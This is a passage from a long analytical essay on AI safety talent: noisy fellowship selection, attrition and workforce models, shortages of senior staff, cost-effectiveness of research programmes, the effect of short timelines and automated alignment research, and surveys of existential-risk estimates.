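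The data also cannot rule out a selection effect, because mentors rate only the people who were admitted. A fellow with a poor coding score must usually have impressed the selectors in some other way, perhaps with excellent research, while a fellow with a very high score may have been admitted with a weaker application otherwise. Coding ability could therefore be useful across all applicants and still show no relationship with performance among those admitted. Any attempt to judge selection by looking only at the people selected has the same problem.

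Application scores also showed little relation to performance on an outside test. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream that set applicants a five-hour engineering task, designed independently of MATS's scoring. For the 87 people who completed it, MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between the overall application score and the task score, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26. The correlation would probably be higher in the full pool, because these applicants had all passed several rounds of selection and their scores fell in a narrow range. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that applications better predicted who would publish after the programme, but it tested its predictions on the same small groups it had used to make them.

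Selectors also disagree with one another. Neel Nanda, who runs his own selection process alongside MATS's, had 23 trainees in the summer 2026 pool. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 of them did not advance on their application scores, but that streams ranked eight of those, possibly through Nanda's own process. He may have learned something from working with them that no application could show, or he may have favoured people he knew. Their later work should help to show which. An applicant assessed only by the general scoring system would have had no second chance.

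### A worked example of selection error

Suppose ability is normally distributed among the 2,203 applicants, and MATS makes its 126 offers to those with the highest selection scores. If the score correlated perfectly with ability, the offers would go to the 126 most able applicants. The table shows how many of the 126 most able would get offers if the correlation were lower.

| Correlation between score and ability | Share of the ablest 126 chosen | People chosen | People missed |
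|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | 19 | 107 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 32 | 94 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 51 | 75 |

The middle row is a reasonable guess, but the 0.5 is assumed. Some of MATS's results for past fellows are above 0.5 and some are below, and they measure agreement with mentors' ratings, which are an imperfect guide to ability. Real selection also has several stages, and interviews and work tests may correct some of the errors made in judging written applications.

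With a correlation of 0.5, selection still raises the chosen group's average ability to one standard deviation above the mean for all applicants, about half the gain from perfect selection. The 94 able people whom MATS misses are on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the applicant mean, and the 94 people it chooses in their place are about 0.6 above it.

Missing an applicant is a loss only if they are better than the person chosen instead. This is true of all 94 people missed in the example, because they are by definition among the ablest 126 and the people who took their places are not. The example suggests that the 2,077 people without an offer include most of the very best applicants, but a randomly chosen rejected applicant would be better than a randomly chosen fellow only about one time in five.

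Missing the cut also doesn't always mean leaving the field, since some of the 94 would win a place at another fellowship or return the following year. The filter argument fails for those who quit because they mistook a noisy result for a reliable one.

### Who fills the place

The loss from a departure also depends on who fills the place. Suppose, in the same example, that a typical fellow drops out and MATS offers the place to the applicant with the next-highest score. The replacement's expected ability is about 0.8 standard deviations above the pool's average, compared with 1.0 for the fellow, so the expected loss is small. It would be about five times as large if a random rejected applicant filled the place.

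MATS seems to have plenty of replacements for fellows who leave early. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people accepted offers for summer 2026 and 63 more were on the waiting list. Losing one fellow before the programme starts therefore probably does little harm on average, although it could do a lot if that fellow was exceptional. A fellow who leaves two years later is harder to replace, because the programme has already spent money and mentors' time on training them.

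For senior posts, there may be no replacement. If a post stays empty for six months because nobody else can do the job, the field loses the full six months of work. MATS also found in its interviews with hiring managers that AI automation was raising the standard human researchers had to meet, so a next-best candidate who would have been good enough a few years ago may not be good enough now.

Filling one vacancy can also create another. If a safety non-profit hires an engineer from a second one, the second then has a vacancy to fill. The chain ends when someone joins from outside the field or an employer stops trying to fill the vacancy. The field's loss is the sum of the changes at every organisation in the chain, but the first employer sees only its own. Founders are different because they would not have been competing for an existing job, and perhaps nobody else will start the organisation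 they would have started.

### The dispute over growth and quality

Keeping more newcomers would make the field larger, but people disagree about whether it would make the field better. Wentworth has argued that AI safety draws people towards problems they can make progress on, whether or not solving them would make very powerful AI safe. In his view, student groups recruit fairly typical science undergraduates, few of whom can see how to start on the hard problems. He thinks those problems require roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, though not necessarily a doctorate.

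Kidd disagrees that growth threatens quality. If outreach attracts many weaker people, he argues, grantmakers and programmes such as MATS can enforce high standards later, and forums can tighten their moderation. Funders could also slow growth as a last resort. He points out that most clever people work outside AI safety, so recruiting more widely might not lower the average. Even if it did, more researchers could produce more useful work in total. Kidd acknowledges an obvious conflict of interest, because he runs an organisation that grows by recruiting newcomers.

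A critic who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that later selection does not stay reliable. In the critic's view, people who think they deserve a place learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, which makes good candidates harder to recognise. Some also push for lower standards, which the critic compared to pressure on elite universities to make admission easier and inflate grades. Kidd reported little such pressure and said that MATS had raised its standards every year for four years.

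They also disagreed about whether the quality of MATS fellows had fallen. The critic thought the median fellow had become clearly worse over several cohorts, and said that half the fellows could not explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of the programme. Kidd called this incorrect and cited falling acceptance rates and rising mentor ratings, placements and coding scores. The critic replied that acceptance rates would fall if more people were trying to game the process. A participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had fallen slightly. This participant found more people impressive in the fourth cohort, but also more who seemed very incompetent, and said that most of the eighth were concerned about existential risk.

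The later analysis supports neither account very well. MATS found that mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten from the sixth cohort to the ninth, and that the share of highly rated fellows stayed at about 25% to 35%. Ratings didn't rise, as Kidd had said, but they didn't collapse either. The cohorts may not be comparable, however, because many of the mentors changed and mentors may grade each cohort against their expectations. Kidd accepted that a growing number of mentors cared mainly about how well fellows carried out research, usually in machine learning, rather than how well they understood AI safety strategy. He considered this an advantage. If Wentworth is right about the field, high ratings from these mentors could mean only that MATS is good at finding people to work on the wrong problems.

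Whether someone who leaves would have contributed depends heavily on the standard used to judge them. In the scoring formula, mathematics made up 7% of the empirical score and machine-learning engineering 17.5%, so a gifted mathematician with little engineering experience could score badly and leave. Wentworth would probably regret that more than the loss of a competent engineer. Kidd wants more people of many kinds, but some of the mentors he relies on would have little use for the mathematician.

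Some people's contribution might even be negative. Another participant in the discussion had helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020. The person they saw change most clearly was a programmer who at first had little interest in AI safety, came to want to work on it, and within months took a job at OpenAI making AI more capable. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. But if making AI more capable increases the danger, keeping a newcomer in the field is not necessarily a gain.

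A programme can remove obstacles without lowering the standards by which it judges research. In the winter of 2022–23, MATS introduced support staff who helped fellows with problems they would not take to the mentors who evaluated them. Such help keeps more capable people in a programme, and both sides of the dispute could support it if they agreed on who was capable.

### When leaving is the right decision

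In *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, Dan MacKinlay (2025) models an attempt to enter the field as a gamble. His example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her thirties who donates about a tenth of her income and has saved enough for six months without work. She is deciding whether to spend that time applying for AI safety jobs. The model compares what she gives up while searching with what she expects to gain from a job.

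Four quantities matter: the yearly cost of being out of work (*c*), the number of suitable openings per year (*λ*), the yearly value of the new job to her beyond that of her old one (*s*), and the rate at which she discounts the future (*ρ*). Discounting makes a job that is worth *s* a year worth *s*/*ρ* in total. If each application succeeds with probability *p*, a year of searching brings an expected gain of *λps*/*ρ*. The attempt is worthwhile when that exceeds *c*, so the break-even chance per application is

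*p\** = *cρ* / (*λs*).

Suppose a year out of work would cost Alice $50,000, and there are 24 suitable openings a year. The new job would cost her $78,000 a year in lower pay and lost donations, but she values the work as highly as $100,000 of donations a year, for a net gain of $22,000 a year. At a discount rate of one-third, the job is worth $66,000 to her in total. She therefore breaks even if each application has about a 3.2% chance of leading to an offer (50,000 / (24 × 66,000)). At that rate, 12 applications over six months would give her about a 32% chance of at least one offer, so she could reasonably try even though she would fail about two times out of three.

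MacKinlay leaves Alice's pay out of the field's calculation, because wages only move money from one person to another. If she fails, the field loses the donations she would have made during those six months, say $9,000. If she succeeds, it gains the difference between her work and that of the person who would otherwise have got the job. If that difference is worth $100,000 a year, or $300,000 in total after discounting, the field benefits from her attempt whenever her chance of success is above 3%.

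If Alice's chance of success is 10%, then, trying is against her own interests but would still benefit the field on average. More applicants give employers a better choice, while the applicants bear the losses when they fail. Careers advisers who care mainly about the field could sincerely encourage many people to make attempts that will leave most of them worse off.

Alice may also try when her attempt isn't worthwhile for the field. Suppose the next candidate is nearly as good, so that hiring Alice instead would improve the work by only $5,000 a year. The field would then gain $15,000 in total, and her attempt would be worthwhile for it only if she had at least a 60% chance of success. If Alice counts the whole value of the job as her own contribution, she will still try with a 32% chance. But if she counts only the improvement, the pay cut outweighs it, and she should keep her old job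 and keep donating.

MacKinlay's model therefore depends heavily on how talent is distributed. If the distribution is light-tailed, exceptional people are not far ahead of good ones, and the expected gap between a successful applicant and the person she displaces stays about the same however many people apply. If it is heavy-tailed, a few people are vastly better than the rest. Someone who wins a job against a very large field may be one of them, so the expected gap grows with the number of applicants. Encouraging thousands of people to apply can be worthwhile if the distribution is heavy-tailed and wasteful if it is light-tailed. Nobody knows which distribution describes AI safety, and mentors' ratings on a ten-point scale could hardly reveal someone a hundred times as productive as their peers.

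The model also assumes that employers always recognise the best candidates. If ability is normally distributed and we use the correlation of 0.5 from the earlier example, a larger pool would bring only about half the improvement, and the field's break-even chance for Alice would double from 3% to 6%. MacKinlay warns that treating applications as independent makes Alice too optimistic. If she lacks a skill that one employer wants, similar employers will probably want it too, so her twelfth rejection should lower her estimate of her chances even though her first was weak evidence.

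Stopping can therefore be right for capable people as well as weak ones. Alice should stop when her chance of getting an offer in the time she can spend trying falls below her own break-even point, even if the field would gain from another attempt. She could instead donate the $25,000 that six months out of work would cost her, which has a more certain benefit. The costs are usually lower for people early in their careers, who give up less salary to try. They also differ for people who care about several causes. One reader of MacKinlay's analysis was considering a move into AI safety but donated only to animal welfare, so the attempt would reduce funding for animal welfare in order to add labour to AI safety.

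For someone in Alice's position, the hardest number to estimate is her own chance of success. MATS's 5.7% is a starting point, but it is an average over one fellowship's applicants and doesn't cover jobs for senior engineers. *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, by a former developer whose own attempt failed, declines to advise others and tells them to look for a good survey of people who have tried. No such survey can cover those who gave up until someone follows up with rejected applicants.

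## What departures cost the field's future capacity

The field's capacity depends on the quality of its work, the number of people it can train and how well its organisations run, as well as on headcount. Losing a fellow can therefore reduce capacity even if the next person on the waiting list takes the place. For example, if two research groups each employ 12 people but only one has a competent head of operations, that group can probably hire a thirteenth person without trouble, while the other may struggle to manage the 12 it has.

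### How attrition limits the size of the field

A simple stock-and-flow model shows how departures add up. Let *N* be the number of people working in the field this year, *a* the share who leave each year and *e* the number who enter. Then

*N* next year = (1 − *a*)*N* + *e*.

If *e* people enter the field each year and a fraction *a* of the workforce leaves, the workforce settles at *e*/*a* people, the size at which departures equal arrivals. With 300 entrants a year, the field settles at 1,500 people if 20% leave annually and at 3,000 if 10% do.

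These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured yearly attrition across AI safety. Benjamin Todd's five-year estimates for effective altruism work out to roughly 2% to 10% a year, but they are for people leaving a movement rather than a job.

Lower attrition takes years to have its full effect. Suppose the field has settled at 1,500 people and then either halves its annual attrition to 10% or doubles its entrants to 600 a year. Either change would eventually bring it to 3,000 people, but after five years it would have about 2,100 with the lower attrition and about 2,500 with the extra entrants.

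| | At the start | Attrition halved, after 5 years | Entrants doubled, after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 1,500 | 2,114 | 2,508 |
| People with at least five years' experience | 492 | 886 | 492 |

Recruiting more people grows the field faster than cutting attrition, but nobody who joins after the change can have more than five years' experience by the end of the period, and most have much less. This gap in experience remains once the field has settled at 3,000 people. About 1,770 of them would have at least five years' experience if the field had cut attrition, compared with about 980 if it had recruited more.

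When a junior leaves now, the field may therefore have one fewer manager some years later. In its job advertisement *Research Manager* (2026), MATS asks for two to five years' experience in areas such as project management, research or mentoring. Founders can take longer to develop. Asya recounts in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) that someone handed Marius Hobbhahn a book on superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015. He began safety research on a grant in 2022, went through MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research. If he had given up in 2022, a survey would have recorded the loss of one grant recipient, and nobody would have known that the field had also lost a future organisation.

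The model assumes that the field can employ everyone who stays. If the field had money and supervisors for only 1,500 posts, halving attrition would not increase the number of staff. It would cut vacancies from 300 to 150 a year, so 150 more newcomers would fail to find a post each year. The share of staff with at least five years' experience in the field would still eventually rise from 33% to 59%. AI safety is probably somewhere between these two cases, since its funding is growing quickly but it is short of supervisors for new staff.

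### The shortage of senior staff

Most of the evidence for this shortage comes from employers. The people MATS Research interviewed thought a senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision fell, so an organisation with money to spare may still be unable to hire more people. Some larger employers had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount limits prevented it.

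AI safety organisations have wanted managers since at least 2024, when MATS published *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*. From 31 interviews, MATS found that growing organisations (10 to 30 staff) prioritised strong managers and communicators alongside researchers who could run experiments.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes research managers as particularly hard to find. They keep projects on track and help researchers develop, but they don't have to be great researchers themselves. One manager can affect many people's work. According to MATS's *Senior Research Manager*, another job advertisement, the team one such manager leads supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows.

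Senior operations staff are also scarce. Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they want programme managers who already know it. Żurek reports that for the top operations jobs they mostly find juniors who are committed to the mission or experienced people who are not. Leaving one of these jobs unfilled can stop an organisation from hiring several researchers.

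Some of the scarcity may come from where employers look. Żurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, apart from people who organise effective altruism groups. When a reader questioned this, Żurek explained that such people exist but are hard to search for, because their job titles don't mention field-building. Another reader still found the claim astounding and pointed to the environmental, labour and religious movements, which have decades of experience building organisations. The Sierra Club alone has about four million members and chapters in every American state. If the second reader is right, employers could ease the shortage by searching more widely, without waiting for today's juniors to gain experience.

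Employers have made their strongest claims about grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30m in their first year. It says that when a strong candidate declines an offer, Coefficient often ends up with one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly weaker one, and that the money may then go unspent for another year. Coefficient routinely hires fewer people than it planned, and it had extended the deadline for this round because too few people had applied.

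Several readers doubted that grantmakers were in short supply. One estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time staff and 50 grantmakers, or 28 staff per grantmaker, which did not seem an impossible workload. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio left out the most time-consuming part of the job, finding people to start new organisations. Another reader named five established organisations that could each absorb an extra $10m and asked why they still needed money if funders had so much. The author answered that some organisations wanted a wider range of funders, some extra spending fell below Coefficient's standard, and others were waiting for someone to assess them. Only the last reason involves a shortage of grantmakers. Coefficient could also shorten the queue by investigating each grant less thoroughly, and one commenter thought funders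 were already doing so.

Recruiting employers have a reason to emphasise their need for people, and the published evidence relies heavily on MATS and Coefficient. Żurek found almost nothing public on hiring needs in policy organisations and no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. Still, employers report the same difficulty in research management, operations and grantmaking, so the shortage of senior people is probably real, though its size is unknown. Two people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, the 2026 study of experienced professionals and employers, wanted a public record of the skills that organisations have and lack, which would help to measure the shortage.

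### Which departures cost most

A field can have too many juniors and too few seniors at the same time because juniors need seniors to be useful. For example, a research group with five senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors can employ only 15 juniors, however many good applicants it has. Fellowships can train a junior in months, but a supervisor takes years to develop, so expanding fellowships rapidly makes the imbalance worse at first.

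The same constraint applies to grantmaking. Coefficient has hired several grantmakers straight from university or graduate school who were soon directing large sums, but according to its recruitment post, it can hire only so many such people before it needs more experienced managers. Żurek suspects that foundations cannot expand their teams much faster than they already do without losing quality. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical safety team tripled in the same period.

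Who leaves affects the field's future capacity more than how many leave. Suppose a group has five senior researchers who each supervise three juniors, and 65 people apply for the 15 junior places. If one of the 50 rejected applicants gives up on the field, the group still fills every place. If a junior leaves after two years, the group can refill the post, but the replacement lacks those two years of experience. If a senior researcher leaves, three juniors lose their supervisor, and the group must overload the other four seniors or employ fewer juniors.

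On this reasoning, most newcomers who give up before their first job reduce the field's future capacity only slightly. Someone else takes the junior post and gains the experience, so in five years the field will have about as many managers as if they had stayed. The exceptions are outstanding researchers whom selectors missed and founders who would have created posts for others.

Experienced people from other professions are the clearest exception. A former hospital administrator who gives up after a year of applications might have been running a research group's operations within months, so her departure worsens the shortage almost immediately. Employers also find records like hers the hardest to assess. Difficulty navigating the field therefore probably reduces capacity more when it drives away experienced people than when it drives away recent graduates.

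### Quality-adjusted research years

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) describes the most detailed attempt to put a number on future research, a model built for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The model counts research in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 40 hours of work a week for 50 weeks by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, working now and at peak productivity. The work is on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

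The model adjusts for anyone who differs from that standard. An hour of a professor's research counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour from an engineer or PhD student counts as a tenth of one. For each participant in a programme, the expected total is

*S* × *A* × ∫ (*h* × *r* × *p* × *d* × *q*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to 60 years,

where *S* is the weight for the type of job and *A* the person's ability. Inside the integral, *h* is the amount of research done, *r* its relevance, *p* the person's productivity compared with their peak, *d* a discount for work done later and *q* the probability that they are still in the AI profession. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

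In one worked example, a $200,000 programme enrols ten undergraduates who graduate in two years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then do relevant research for 58 years. Without the programme, their research would be irrelevant to safety. The programme therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 years of relevant research per participant, or 11.6 years in total, which is 58 years per million dollars. This simplified version assumes that nobody leaves. If 10% of the remaining scientists left each year, each would work for about ten years on average instead of 58, and the result would fall to about 10 years per million dollars.

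The full model adds more realistic assumptions about careers, ability and research topics. Its last step adjusts for productivity, the chance of staying and the time discount together.

| Programme | Research years per $1m before the last adjustment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for school pupils | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | 2,800 | 140 |
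| Research stipends for undergraduates | 18,000 | 340 |

The adjustment cuts the estimates by a factor of 20 to about 70. The student group's estimates fall least because the group includes PhD students, who start producing research sooner. The published results don't separate the effect of staying from the other two. Also, the variable *q* is the chance of remaining in AI of any kind, so someone who moves from safety research to making chatbots more powerful still counts as staying. The loss can appear in the model only as a fall in relevance.

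The next table uses a separate calculation to show roughly how much staying matters for one person who could work for up to 40 years. The model discounts the value of research by 20% for each year of delay, on the grounds that early work can shape a small, fast-growing field.

| Yearly attrition | Expected years of work | After a 20% yearly discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 3.6 |
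| 20% | 5.0 | 2.8 |

Cutting attrition from 20% to 10% nearly doubles the expected years of work but raises their discounted value by only 29%, because most of the extra work comes late. For a student who needs five years to become useful, the same cut more than doubles the discounted value, from 0.30 to 0.69 research years, because many more students would stay long enough to contribute.

The model's inputs are mostly quick guesses, adjusted by the Center's staff and outside practitioners, and its results depend heavily on the chosen weights. Funding one talented scientist for a year scores 84 research years because the model's builders assumed that this person is ten times as able as average and works on a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one. Funding a PhD student for five years scores 8.7. These weights support the view that senior departures do the most damage, but only because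 the builders had already assumed large differences in value.

The unit also counts only technical research, so a grantmaker, a lobbyist or a head of operations counts as zero unless someone models how they increase other people's research. The model therefore cannot measure the loss of the people whom employers seem to find hardest to replace.

### Keeping someone or recruiting a replacement

Field-builders often justify recruitment with a multiplier argument. Asya, who works on Coefficient's capacity-building team, argues that someone who spends a short time persuading an equally talented friend to work in the field for life nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution. Persuading a capable colleague not to leave has a similar effect, and the colleague is already trained. The gain is smaller than this if the friend would have joined anyway or a good replacement would have taken the colleague's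 job.

Some evidence suggests that recruitment works. In 2023 Asya's team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and 60% listed a programme or organisation that the team funded as one of the four main influences on their careers. But the funder ran the survey and found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing. People who had encountered the same programmes and then left the field were unlikely to be in the sample.

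Cost figures are scarcer. In the discussion of Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, a rough comparison with the Center for AI Safety's model puts the cost of producing a new researcher at $30,000. For the sake of the comparison, it assumes that each researcher goes on to do ten quality-adjusted research years. That gives 333 such years per million dollars, close to the 340 for undergraduate stipends. The $30,000 excludes what later employers spend on training.

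Even so, $30,000 is a useful starting point. At 20% yearly attrition, about half of all recruits are still in the field after three years. Replacing one person with three years' experience therefore takes about two recruits and $60,000, plus their supervisors' time. Replacing someone with five years' experience takes about three recruits and $90,000. The field also has to wait for the recruits to gain that experience, and recruiting more people doesn't shorten the wait.

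The cost of keeping someone depends on how well the support reaches people who would otherwise leave. If a programme spends *c* on each person and lowers attrition by *Δ*, each person it keeps costs *c*/*Δ*. Support at $3,000 a head that cuts attrition from 20% to 15% costs $60,000 per person kept, the same as replacing someone with three years' experience. If it cuts attrition only to 19%, the cost is $300,000. In both cases, most of the money goes to people whose decision the support doesn't change.

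Cheaper support has to retain fewer people to break even. The earlier proposal for mental health support across the field had a guessed cost of $300,000. If replacing someone with three years' experience costs $60,000, the program would break even by keeping five such people who would otherwise have left, before counting any improvement in the work of those who would have stayed anyway.

Funders could also limit the cost by insuring people who try to start field-building projects, as a reader of Asya's post proposed. Those who failed and could not find another decent job would receive $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years, or at most $120,000 to $300,000 each. The reader expected most to find work within a few months, and three months of payments would total $6,000 to $15,000. Such a guarantee might persuade people without savings to try, though a funder would have to decide in advance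 whom to cover and what counts as a decent job.

Replacing someone also means losing work while the post is vacant. One technology professional in the 2026 interviews thought the best hiring processes in large companies made an offer to the first candidate who met every requirement, without waiting to compare everyone. This would shorten the vacancy, but the employer might miss a better candidate who applied later.

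No programme has published what it spends to keep one additional person in AI safety, so the comparison with the cost of recruitment is hypothetical. On these figures, recruitment is probably the cheaper way to add juniors, who are already plentiful. Retention looks better for people who have two or more years' experience and are nearly able to supervise others.

### If transformative AI is near

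Much of this reasoning depends on people having several years to gain experience. Some researchers expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, before today's students could become managers. Lermen (2026) cites two forecasts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI research and development will be able to run without human involvement by the end of that year.

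A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* guessed that about half of those who start studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The commenter thought field-builders should already be giving less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

In the workforce model, a two-year horizon misses most of the benefit of lower attrition. Halving attrition in a field of 1,500 adds 150 people after one year and 285 after two. Over ten years it adds about 6,200 person-years of work, of which only 435, or 7%, fall in the first two years. Doubling recruitment adds 540 people by the second year, but none of them has had long to learn the work.

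Replying to a reader who raised the same worry, Asya accepted that short timelines weaken the case for working with school pupils, but said she had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of becoming involved. Hobbhahn took eight years to go from first reading about the problem to founding an organisation, which is consistent with her observation because contributing to a project takes less experience than setting one up. Another commenter argued that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that people do more good by helping others understand what is happening with AI. On this view, newcomers who write or advise governments don't have to outperform a model at research. The person who had raised the objection agreed that it applied much less to policy and communications.

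Nobody knows when artificial general intelligence will arrive. 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (2026) sets out three scenarios, ranging from arrival by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. Todd argues that not everyone has to plan for the shortest, because a new graduate and a senior government official have very different amounts of influence now. A field that prepared only for 2028 would have too few experienced people if progress then slowed.

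In the Center for AI Safety's model, the student group ranks first of the four programmes when future research is discounted very heavily, because its PhD students will be productive soonest, and joint last when the discount is very low. Short timelines similarly favour people who are useful today over those who might be useful in 2032. If timelines are short, losing a first-year undergraduate matters less, but losing a research manager this winter matters no less.

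### If AI does more of the research

Extra researchers might also matter less because AI can do their work. Current models can already do some of it. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) reports that they can write research code from a description with some human supervision.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on small models and used the results to improve their next attempt. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in technical safety research proposed methods for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems,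 and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose or build the measures of success, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. But the people the agents beat were not beginners. A newcomer whose main skill is implementing other people's ideas has little to add to that kind of project.

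Good benchmarks already existed for all the problems in the study. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) deals with tasks that are harder to score. Researchers cannot safely release a powerful AI to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge how much the results mean. They must also combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake. If 20 studies all depend on one faulty assumption, their agreement gives false confidence.

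Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, expect AI-made errors to be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents built from the same model may also repeat one another's errors. In the early stages of automation, people would still set the direction of research and judge whether the evidence was good enough. Later they would act more like a funder evaluating the results of a grant. Both jobs require experience, and the second requires enough to assess ideas the reviewer did not come up with.

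Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, reaches a similar view of what will remain scarce. In March, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within six to 12 months, but not to replace human judgement for at least 18 months. That judgement includes turning a vague worry about AI into a precise question and deciding which questions matter. Africa recommends that funders stop paying for people who mainly implement experiments, and invest in researchers with good judgement and the tools to make them more productive. The forecast for judgement is less certain than the one for coding, because Africa found little quantitative evidence on it and thought AI reasoning might improve suddenly.

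Employers told MATS Research that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite. They expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people who could choose research directions, direct AI systems and deal with other people. MATS has not formally checked how accurate the predictions in its 2024 report were.

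Forecasters disagree about how far automation will go. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with AI's abilities. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* points out that the main forecasts treat all AI research as one category. AI might speed up work on making models more powerful much sooner than work on making them safe, because gains in power are easier to measure. The field would then need more people for the parts of safety research that AI had not yet sped up.

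Automation therefore makes some departures less harmful to the field and others more harmful. The field can more easily spare a junior who runs standard experiments, provided it doesn't need that person to become a senior later. But people have usually learned judgement by doing junior work under supervision. If employers stop hiring for that work, they will also stop training the people who could check what the AI produces. Training takes years, so an employer who expects human judgement to matter into the 2030s has to start now, while one who expects full automation by 2028 has little reason to pay for it.

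## How the loss bears on humanity's future

A smaller or less experienced AI safety field matters to people outside it only if its work changes the chance of a catastrophe. The usual case for thinking so is an expected-value argument, which multiplies the size of a possible loss by its probability:

1. There is some probability, *P*, that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Safety work can remove part of *P*.
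3. One more contributor removes a small further part, *Δ*.
4. A catastrophe would destroy something of value *V*: the lives of about 8 billion people, and perhaps all the generations that would have followed.

The loss when a contributor leaves is therefore *Δ* × *V*, minus the value of what a replacement would achieve and of what the person would have left undone by leaving later anyway. *P* is not in this product, but it limits *Δ*, since nobody can reduce a risk of 0.4% by more than 0.4 percentage points.

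### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Some of the highest estimates come from people who already work on the problem. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed their guests, leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk and AI safety, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the figures also cover nuclear war and other causes. Some respondents thought disempowerment much more likely than extinction, and one put extinction alone below 10%.

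People who doubt the danger seldom choose careers working on it or get invited to such a summit. One critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. Self-selection can have a large effect even outside the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk put the risk at about 50% on average before the event began. AI researchers had given a median of 5% on nearly the same question.

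The 5% is the median answer in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people with papers at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would ever cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Their mean was 16.2%, far above the median, because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Slightly different wordings of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%. About 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

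A larger survey seems at first to contradict this one. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey from the summer of 2024, which collected 4,260 responses and asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. About 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment or control, compared with 11% for malicious use. 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) adds that the share naming existential risk was similar in universities and industry.

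The two results are compatible, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, because they think a single number hides how uncertain researchers are and how much their views differ. Their response rate was 7.6%, so their sample may not be representative either.

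Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. The least concerned experts knew the fewest AI safety concepts. Learning the concepts may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about them.

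Specialist forecasters give lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a lesser disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

| Group | Outcome | Median |
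|---|---|---|
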